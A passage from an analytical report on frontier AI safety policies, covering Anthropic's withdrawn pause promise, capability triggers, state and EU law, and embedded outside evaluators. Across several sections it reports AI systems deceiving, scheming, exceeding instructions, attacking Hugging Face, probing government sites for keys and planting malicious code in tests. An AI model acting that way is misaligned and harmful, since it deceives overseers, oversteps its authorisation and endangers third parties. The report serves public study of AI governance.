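| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause | Stronger safeguards depend on rivals adopting them too, or on Anthropic having a clear lead |

The second version still attached duties to the escape clause. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic never used the clause, and instead rewrote the policy so that it no longer needed one.

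Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to the ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what its rivals do, but it moves the more demanding measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is a security standard, defined by the research institute RAND, that would protect model weights from theft by governments. Anthropic said it made the change because its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

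Instead of promising to pause, Anthropic now publishes safety goals with dates, which it calls non-binding, and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are clearly better, if the cost is comparable.

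The rewrite also removed a threshold. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold for automated research, two weeks after Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level one. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks from its newest model on 10 February, so it had already done much of the work for that model, but that rule no longer required it to do the same for later models.

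### Karnofsky's argument about pressure

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the harsh consequences of crossing the higher thresholds had started to affect how Anthropic assessed risk. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach those thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against theft by governments, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. He also doubted it would do the public much good, since rivals would carry on and the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade governments.

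Under those conditions, people have a strong reason to conclude that a model is below the threshold. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the evidence left plenty of room for judgment, so the pressure could have affected a decision without anyone lying.

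Some European governments used accounting tricks to meet the deficit limit for joining the euro, which fits the argument. A capability threshold is even easier to argue about than a deficit. Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The goal of protecting against jailbreaks met that description. The requirements for ASL-4, however, seemed so far out of reach that staff were tempted to gamble on unlikely solutions, or to make small improvements and hope the threshold was a long way off.

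If he is right, Anthropic should have found it easier after February 2026 to declare thresholds crossed, because doing so no longer implied a pause. The record since then gives his argument little support. On 26 May the company made its novel-weapons threshold harder to reach by changing the test from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it could substitute for scarce experts. In June it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the new threshold, but the model would probably have crossed the old one.

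The models may really have been below both higher thresholds. Companies also have reasons other than a pause to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, such as bad publicity, worried investors and new regulation. Removing the harshest consequence therefore leaves some of this pressure in place and gives up whatever that consequence was achieving. Another remedy would be to keep the consequence and let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

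### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had always said that it could revise its policy, and Karnofsky complains that people treated an early draft of an idea as sacred. Critics reply that the company's own staff encouraged this. Zvi Mowshowitz collects much of the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When someone complained that the 2023 policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argues that Anthropic used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety and to dismiss its critics.

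Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded much of this. He wrote that the company's text and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more rigid than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment, including his own. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

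The timing looks bad for Anthropic, because it withdrew the promise just as the promise was becoming likely to matter. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, before the company had activated even ASL-3, and Thomas says many employees could see early discussion of it by January of that year, so it was probably not a sudden retreat over one model. Anthropic also said that it had chosen to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. The two sides therefore largely agree about what happened, but disagree about whether a company behaves well by withdrawing a promise in advance because it expects to find it too burdensome.

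Mowshowitz thinks a company that changes its policy early and openly behaves better than one that waits and changes it silently just before a release. He still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and should lose trust as a result. Habryka takes a similar view. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and supports abandoning it, but wants the company held to account for having published it. The critics mostly complain that Anthropic gained credit for a promise it was never likely to keep, and they say nobody should now rely on similar promises. Most of them don't argue that Anthropic should have paused because of the policy alone.

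Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, mainly because a company that hasn't promised to pause is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding the same reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. On reflection they became more positive, because they had never thought a pause likely and the escape clause had made the promise conditional anyway. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or invoked the escape clause and argued that its extra contribution to the danger was small, but they prefer its admission that it would not pause.

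Their argument is persuasive if those were the only options, but they also suggest promises that Anthropic could easily have made without depending on rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. If Anthropic dropped the pause only because it was unrealistic, it had little reason to leave these out.

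### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also added safeguards when it thought a model might have reached a trigger. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that can operate a computer, as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework. It had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level and released the product. It made a similar choice for cybersecurity in 2026. Both times it responded much as Anthropic had, adding filters and monitoring without a long delay.

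GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which was a harder test because it called for a halt in development, not just extra filters. OpenAI announced the result in early September 2026 and had the model on the market by 28 September, so any delay after the announcement lasted less than four weeks. It is hard to say which rule OpenAI was following, because it had been rewriting the framework since August.

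Google DeepMind uses early warnings, which go off before a model reaches one of the company's thresholds. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the warning for cyberattacks, and it responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Later that year a version called Deep Think set off the warning for chemical and biological weapons, and the company added precautions before releasing it.

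Both companies have been less reliable about telling the public what they found. Lovely notes that Google DeepMind published the first safety report for its leading model weeks after releasing the model in spring 2025, and that the report had little detail. At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. When a report is late, outsiders cannot check whether a model has reached a trigger until people are already using it, even if the company tested it on time. Lovely also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. This is more worrying, since testers in a hurry are more likely to miss an ability altogether.

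Both also added escape clauses in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in February that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. In April OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's clause is stricter, because the company must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. By the end of April, all three developers had said that a rival's behaviour could excuse them from part of their own policies. Each clause is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that if one company is careless, the others could all reduce their precautions.

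### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of a company withholding a finished model did not involve a capability trigger. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately.

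These are alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do, whereas capability triggers depend on what it is able to do. A model can meet a policy's requirements at every capability threshold, including all the required filters, and still be one that its developer cannot trust. A policy with only capability triggers would have given OpenAI no reason to hold this model back.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks the decision was probably sincere, though some people suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI made the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when some users were threatening to switch to Anthropic and investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. Jackson gives the company credit but thinks no private company should make such decisions alone. OpenAI's loss was also limited, since it kept the underlying model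 to build on and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI had also paused training twice in the previous three months, both times because of incidents. The July pause came after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This pause may have lasted several weeks, since *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) still described frontier training as paused on 18 August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the next pause in late September. Agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions, in one case finding developer keys for government data and in another copying public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission to somewhere else on the internet.

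That time, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a readiness condition for ending the pause. It did not say in advance which safeguards would be enough. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that the company had started training again after tightening security and cutting off internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. That was six days after the public announcement on 25 September.

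### Do conditional promises win agreement early?

Supporters hoped if-then commitments would win broad agreement before the danger was visible, since sceptics would lose little by signing. Early adoption supported this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the EU now require large developers to have such a framework.

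However, most of this agreement is about writing and publishing a framework. None of these laws requires a developer to pause when a model reaches a particular capability. Anthropic also admits that its thresholds did little to persuade governments and rivals to act. People could agree on the conditional promise because the sacrifice it required was distant and uncertain. Once the sacrifice came closer, the same uncertainty allowed them to disagree about whether they had to make it.

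Mowshowitz concludes that the whole approach has failed, including much of the work on testing whether a model has reached a threshold. Other critics say that campaigners should have spent those years pressing for rules that applied at once, such as legal liability for harm or limits on new data centres. Karnofsky answers that direct attempts to slow AI down gained even less support. California's experience is some evidence for his view. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, and a year later he signed a law built around published frameworks. Thomas adds that if a rule turns out to be bad, it is better to have tried it voluntarily before anyone wrote it into law.

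The events of 2026 suggest that visible incidents persuade people faster than conditional promises. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown after a summer of incidents, and in September the American and Chinese presidents agreed to share information about AI dangers. But President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

### The missing pause

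Some critics ask readers to imagine that people had written down in 2020 which signs should lead to a pause. The list would probably have included a model that deceives its developers or pretends to share their goals. Models have since done both, at least in tests, and the critics argue that companies should act as if they had promised in 2020 to pause at those signs. This is meant to stop standards from slipping a little with each model until behaviour that would once have caused alarm seems normal.

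They have plenty of recent evidence to use. Outside testers at Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often, and Anthropic released a later version. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had created fake identities and planted malicious code during simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. The institute still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

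One reply is that the imagined promise is too easy to write in hindsight, because a critic can choose the signs that have appeared and leave out those that haven't, such as a model spreading beyond anyone's control. People in 2020 may also have expected deception to appear only in a system powerful enough to get away with it. Karnofsky's objection is more practical. He thinks developers will suspect their models are dangerous long before they can convince anyone else, and that a company pausing alone then would look alarmist while its rivals probably found it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He doesn't rule out one company pausing in other circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to commit to them.

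The critics answer that a pause makes sense when a system looks potentially dangerous, even without proof. This is a good argument for a short pause to investigate, which OpenAI has now shown to be possible. It is a weaker argument for the pause the critics want, which would last until safety researchers agreed on the right precautions and companies had put them in place. Researchers might not agree for years, and a company that stopped alone would have little influence over what the others did in the meantime.

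The main decisions of 2025 and 2026 show which responses capability triggers have produced so far.

| Decision | What prompted it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Possible crossing of a weapons threshold | New filters and security; model released |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible crossing of a biology threshold | New safeguards; model released |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Early warning for weapons | Extra precautions; model released |
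| OpenAI, July 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face by its agents | Training paused, perhaps for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agents exceeding instructions on government sites | Training paused for one or two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | GPT-6.1 Astra withheld; successor released in November |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Safeguards falling behind its models | General release of new advanced models paused |

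When a company acted on a capability trigger, it added safeguards and kept selling. Companies paused after incidents, bad behaviour in tests or a broader worry about safeguards. Anthropic paused in November, nine months after it had stopped promising to do so, and its policy did not require the pause. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. In early December it was still too soon to tell whether the pause met those conditions.

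A filter uses some computing power and annoys some customers, whereas a long pause could make a company lose its position in the market. Unsurprisingly, then, triggers have led companies to add filters. Triggers may also have shortened the pauses that did happen, since a developer that has already built monitoring and security for one trigger has less to build when something goes wrong. But no developer has yet stopped for months because a model reached a capability named in its policy, and the company that made the best-known promise to do so has withdrawn it.

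## Deciding who checks and what a failure costs

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. Scholars of public administration treat this as a problem of accountability. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an "actor" has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum". The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

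A restaurant is accountable to a hygiene inspector in this sense because the inspector can look in the kitchen, question the cook and close the place down. A newspaper critic can judge only what is served. Much outside scrutiny of AI companies has been closer to the critic's.

*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* adds that accountability mostly takes place after the event. That works well enough when a hospital operation is late, since a manager punished this year may do better next year. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, judgment after its release may come too late, so commitments about severe risks also need a forum that can judge before a release.

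### Moving a date and moving a threshold

A weakness of both dates and triggers is that the party a failure would embarrass can often change the rule. EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules when standards bodies and governments were late, and Anthropic raised its novel-weapons threshold shortly before judging a new model against it. These changes differ in how much outsiders can see and how much trouble they cause the party that makes them.

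| Move | Who must agree | What outsiders see | Cost to whoever makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature postpones a date | A majority of lawmakers and, in the EU, of governments | The proposal, the votes and both dates | Months of negotiation and open criticism |
| A company rewrites a threshold | Its own leaders | The old and new texts, if it publishes both | Some bad press |
| A company decides that a model is below the threshold | Its own leaders | The conclusion and part of the evidence | Very little |

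The last of these is the hardest to detect because the text stays the same. It can't happen with a date, because whether 2 August has arrived isn't a matter of judgment. When a legislature postpones a date, though, it releases every company at once, whereas a change to one company's policy releases only that company.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes it slightly harder for large developers to rewrite their safety frameworks. They can still make material changes, but they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days.

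### What the laws add

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

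| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the capability triggers | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can challenge them |
| Who checks | The state attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | The Commission's AI Office, which can test models itself |
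| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Each of these laws uses training compute to decide which models it covers. The American laws mainly require a company to keep its own promises. In the EU, the Commission can find a developer's precautions inadequate even if the developer followed them exactly, and it can order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market.

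Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests on time and whether the right person approved a release. Judging whether the company chose sensible thresholds is harder. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors will also have a reason not to upset them.

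The case for letting companies write their own rules is that they know the most about the technology, and that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Under the law, companies design their own precautions and government can check what they report. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed safety frameworks should be.

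When the law holds a company to its own framework, precise commitments are easier to break than vague ones. A developer that promises to test every three months breaks its promise if it tests after four, while one that says it "may" run certain tests can hardly break its promise. Without minimum standards, SB 53 could therefore reward companies that wrote vague frameworks and penalise those that wrote careful ones.

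The size of the fine also matters. Take a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion (an invented figure). It earns $1 million about every 26 minutes, whereas the largest EU fine would be $600 million. Now suppose that holding back an unsafe model for a month would cost $300 million in sales. A company thinking only about money would wait if:

chance of a fine × size of the fine > cost of waiting

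The EU fine would meet this condition once the chance of a fine exceeded one-half, but the California fine would never meet it for a single violation. Companies also worry about their reputations and other lawsuits, so this comparison understates the effect of the American laws, but a fine of $1 million is unlikely to deter a large developer from releasing a model.

### The first cases

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the attack. SB 53 generally treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the gap a mistake. When the bill passed, Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish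 Line*, reported that legislators had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still opened a formal investigation in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

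Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old area of law that covers conduct harming the community at large, and American states have used it against opioid makers. It can cover conduct that a narrow AI law misses, but it gives the judge no threshold to apply, so the court may have to decide which safeguards were necessary.

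The accusation of deception could matter more for voluntary commitments. A court may be able to penalise a company for falsely telling the public that it has certain safeguards, even though no law required them. A framework would then have some legal force from the day the company published it. The court has not yet ruled, and companies may respond by promising less.

In June, within days of Claude Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model through an export-control directive, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The suspension was a far heavier consequence than any fine in the state laws, but it did not follow from a threshold in a published safety framework, so a company could not easily have prepared for it.

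### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies keep their most important evidence private, so regulators can't judge it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Both companies also signed a White House accord in which they agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

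Anthropic began with METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports, and announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for two of them.

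| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and their records |
| Publication | Its findings, with no veto by Anthropic | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
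| What the company can remove | Sensitive information in agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI's other two partners are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

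Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

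The rule on conversations shows how such limits work. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but perhaps not what. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumors, but it also makes employees less useful as witnesses.

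The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal models may matter even more. A company can run a model for months before selling it, or never sell it, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but cannot publish its results. Its complete findings will go only to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is part of OpenAI's own structure, although OpenAI describes the committee as independent.

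Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing and equipment. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and another partner, the consulting firm Accenture, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That money could pay for far more testing than a nonprofit can manage, but it could also make Accenture reluctant to publish a report that would end the partnership. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support it.

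METR's heavily redacted November assessment of research at Anthropic has already tested the right to publish. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to ask about them. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report. She said the report could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

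This is partial accountability under Bovens's definition. Anthropic explained itself, and the committee could ask questions and criticise the answers. But the committee had to judge without the evidence, and it cannot fine anyone. The evaluators see much more of the evidence but cannot stop a release. Anthropic's worry about helping rivals is reasonable, but a regulator could still read the evidence in confidence, which is how governments handle other commercial secrets.

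### What the 2026 index found

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest recent attempt to grade companies from outside. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine developers answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. xAI got a D, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

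The index found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At OpenAI, senior leaders could override the company's own safety advisers. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. The reviewers found nothing at xAI that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds had no practical effect.

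The index also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Some now supported a pause only if rivals in several countries stopped at the same time, on terms that everyone could verify. Their proposals did not specify what would start or end the pause, or who would rule on disputes.

These grades involve a lot of judgement. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, some of the experts also run advocacy groups, and each expert could weigh the evidence differently. The finding about weak promises is more reliable than the exact grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies.

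### Whether publicity is enough

People who prefer light regulation often argue that publicity is a sufficient penalty, because customers, employees and investors can punish a careless company faster than a court can. Under the Lisbon Strategy, peer pressure achieved little, partly because governments got the European Commission to soften its criticism. AI companies can't soften a critic's report so easily, although they control much of the evidence that goes into it.

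Published expert criticism seems to have quickly improved one risk report, with no regulator involved. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and said it expected the public version to include them.

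The August report had a similar problem. Its public version was more confident than the private one that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. According to Brinsa, METR thought that giving the speedup as "roughly two" would have told readers more. By December, after METR had published its own assessment, Anthropic told the Commons committee that it broadly agreed with the conclusions. Outside scrutiny led Anthropic to accept a franker account, but only after METR had seen the private figures.

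Public attention also helped bring evaluators into OpenAI. Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had caused alarm and Anthropic had promised something similar. OpenAI then delivered a narrower version, which still gave outsiders more access than they had before. But competition with Anthropic may explain that access just as well as embarrassment does.

Other companies have ignored bad publicity for a long time. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, both missed the deadline they had accepted in Seoul for publishing a safety framework. About 17 months after that deadline, and after critics had repeatedly named both companies, the index still recommended that they publish a full one. Neither depends on a reputation for safety the way Anthropic does, so the criticism probably did them little harm. By contrast, five larger developers published fuller frameworks as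 legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

Publicity has also failed to bring back the promises to pause. The index urged Anthropic to restore its promise, but as of early December Anthropic had not done so, although it did pause some releases in November for its own reasons. It is not surprising that embarrassment was enough to get a weak report rewritten, which takes a few weeks, but not to restore a promise to stop, which could make a company lose its lead.

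England's published hospital ratings are no cleaner a test of publicity, because poor ones also put managers' jobs at risk.

Many failures become public only because the company reports them. The Next Web learned from Anthropic's own risk report that the company had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters. A less open company might have hidden the same lapse. If companies get bad headlines for admitting lapses and face no consequences for hiding them, they have a reason to publish less. Penalties for concealment can correct this, and SB 53 partly does so by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protecting employees who report dangers. Employees who fear for their jobs may still say nothing, which is one reason evaluators want to talk to staff without asking permission.

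## Combining a date with a trigger

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and began publishing dated goals for its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that many of the goals require several departments to work together, and that a public date acts as a "forcing function" to make this happen. The roadmap also expresses the hope that other developers will publish similar goals. Anthropic can change its goals at any time, though it says it will try not to lower one simply because it failed to meet it.

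The dates partly depend on a forecast about capabilities. Anthropic thinks that as soon as early 2027 its models could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal isn't due until July 2027, which could be several months too late if the forecast is right.

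### How the dated goals turned out

Anthropic's *Previous goals* archives the goals the company has completed, changed or dropped, so readers can compare the original wording with the result. Anthropic set these goals in February 2026 unless the table gives another month.

| Goal | First date | Later date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customers' data to detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
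| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Recorded as complete on 2 April |
| Study an isolated, highly secure research environment (set in April) | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Moved, then mostly finished by the new date |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output (set in April) | 30 September 2026 | None | Finished on time; Anthropic no longer calls the method "provable" |
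| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Recorded as fulfilled on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | None | Narrowed in July, retired on 19 October |
| Beat outside bounty hunters at getting past its weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished early, on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
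| Monitor all critical AI development centrally | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | None | Open; widened in October |
| Propose how governments can support outside evaluators (set in October) | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI, or explain why not (set in October) | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |

Anthropic has closed seven goals, and it finished five of them early or within about a week of the original date. That is a better record than American agencies have with congressional deadlines. But some of the goals were easy. Anthropic had said it was "highly confident" of finishing the data report and of choosing its security projects, which it could do alone.

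The bounty-hunter goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in meeting it. Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions against three generations of filters. In the 24 resulting comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had described the test in advance, so the result is more convincing than a general claim of progress.

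Anthropic postponed the study of a secure research environment by four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. The delay may have been sensible. When Anthropic reported the study as broadly complete in October, it acknowledged that it had not focused on physical security, which was part of the original goal.

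The goal on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave, had the weakest result. Anthropic originally promised to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July it moved the deadline to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new text, and called this a clarification. If staff rewrote the constitution on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 June, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 August.

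Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after it was due. It had done much of the work but had not tested its arguments about its models' alignment as extensively as it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. The roadmap has had no dated alignment goal since, although Anthropic says it is considering which goals would work best.

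### The case for achievable goals

Karnofsky compares the new goals to those of a runner trying to beat their own best time over five kilometres, who will probably run faster than one trying to break the world record. Before setting the goals, staff therefore asked who would have to help, whether those people thought the work was possible, and when the company might regret having promised it. Missing a goal would mean public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. Karnofsky accepts that this is a weaker incentive than having to stop training models, but he thinks more specific and realistic goals may make up for it.

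The record so far is consistent with his argument but can't prove it, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have finished without public dates. The company decided in May that a dated goal on data retention would not help, since other internal processes were already advancing the work.

An achievable goal may also fall short of what safety requires. If a model could attract government spies in 2027 but the company can only protect it against criminals by then, meeting the goal on time still leaves the model exposed to spies. A company that sets achievable goals therefore also needs to estimate the remaining risk separately, as Anthropic tries to do in its risk reports.

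Anthropic also judges its own progress. It shares the full roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but removes some details from the public version.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures can show what a date and a trigger each contribute. Suppose a dangerous ability will arrive between month 6 and month 42, with every moment in that period equally likely. Safeguards take 12 months to build. A warning sign, such as success on an easier test, appears 6 months before the ability does, but the developer takes 3 months to accept it, which leaves 3 months before the ability arrives.

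On average, a good rule leaves people unprotected for few months and imposes its duty for few months before anyone needs it.

If the safeguards are due at month 24, the ability arrives too early in half of all cases. The gap is then anywhere from 0 to 18 months, or 9 on average. In the other half, the safeguards are early by the same average amount:

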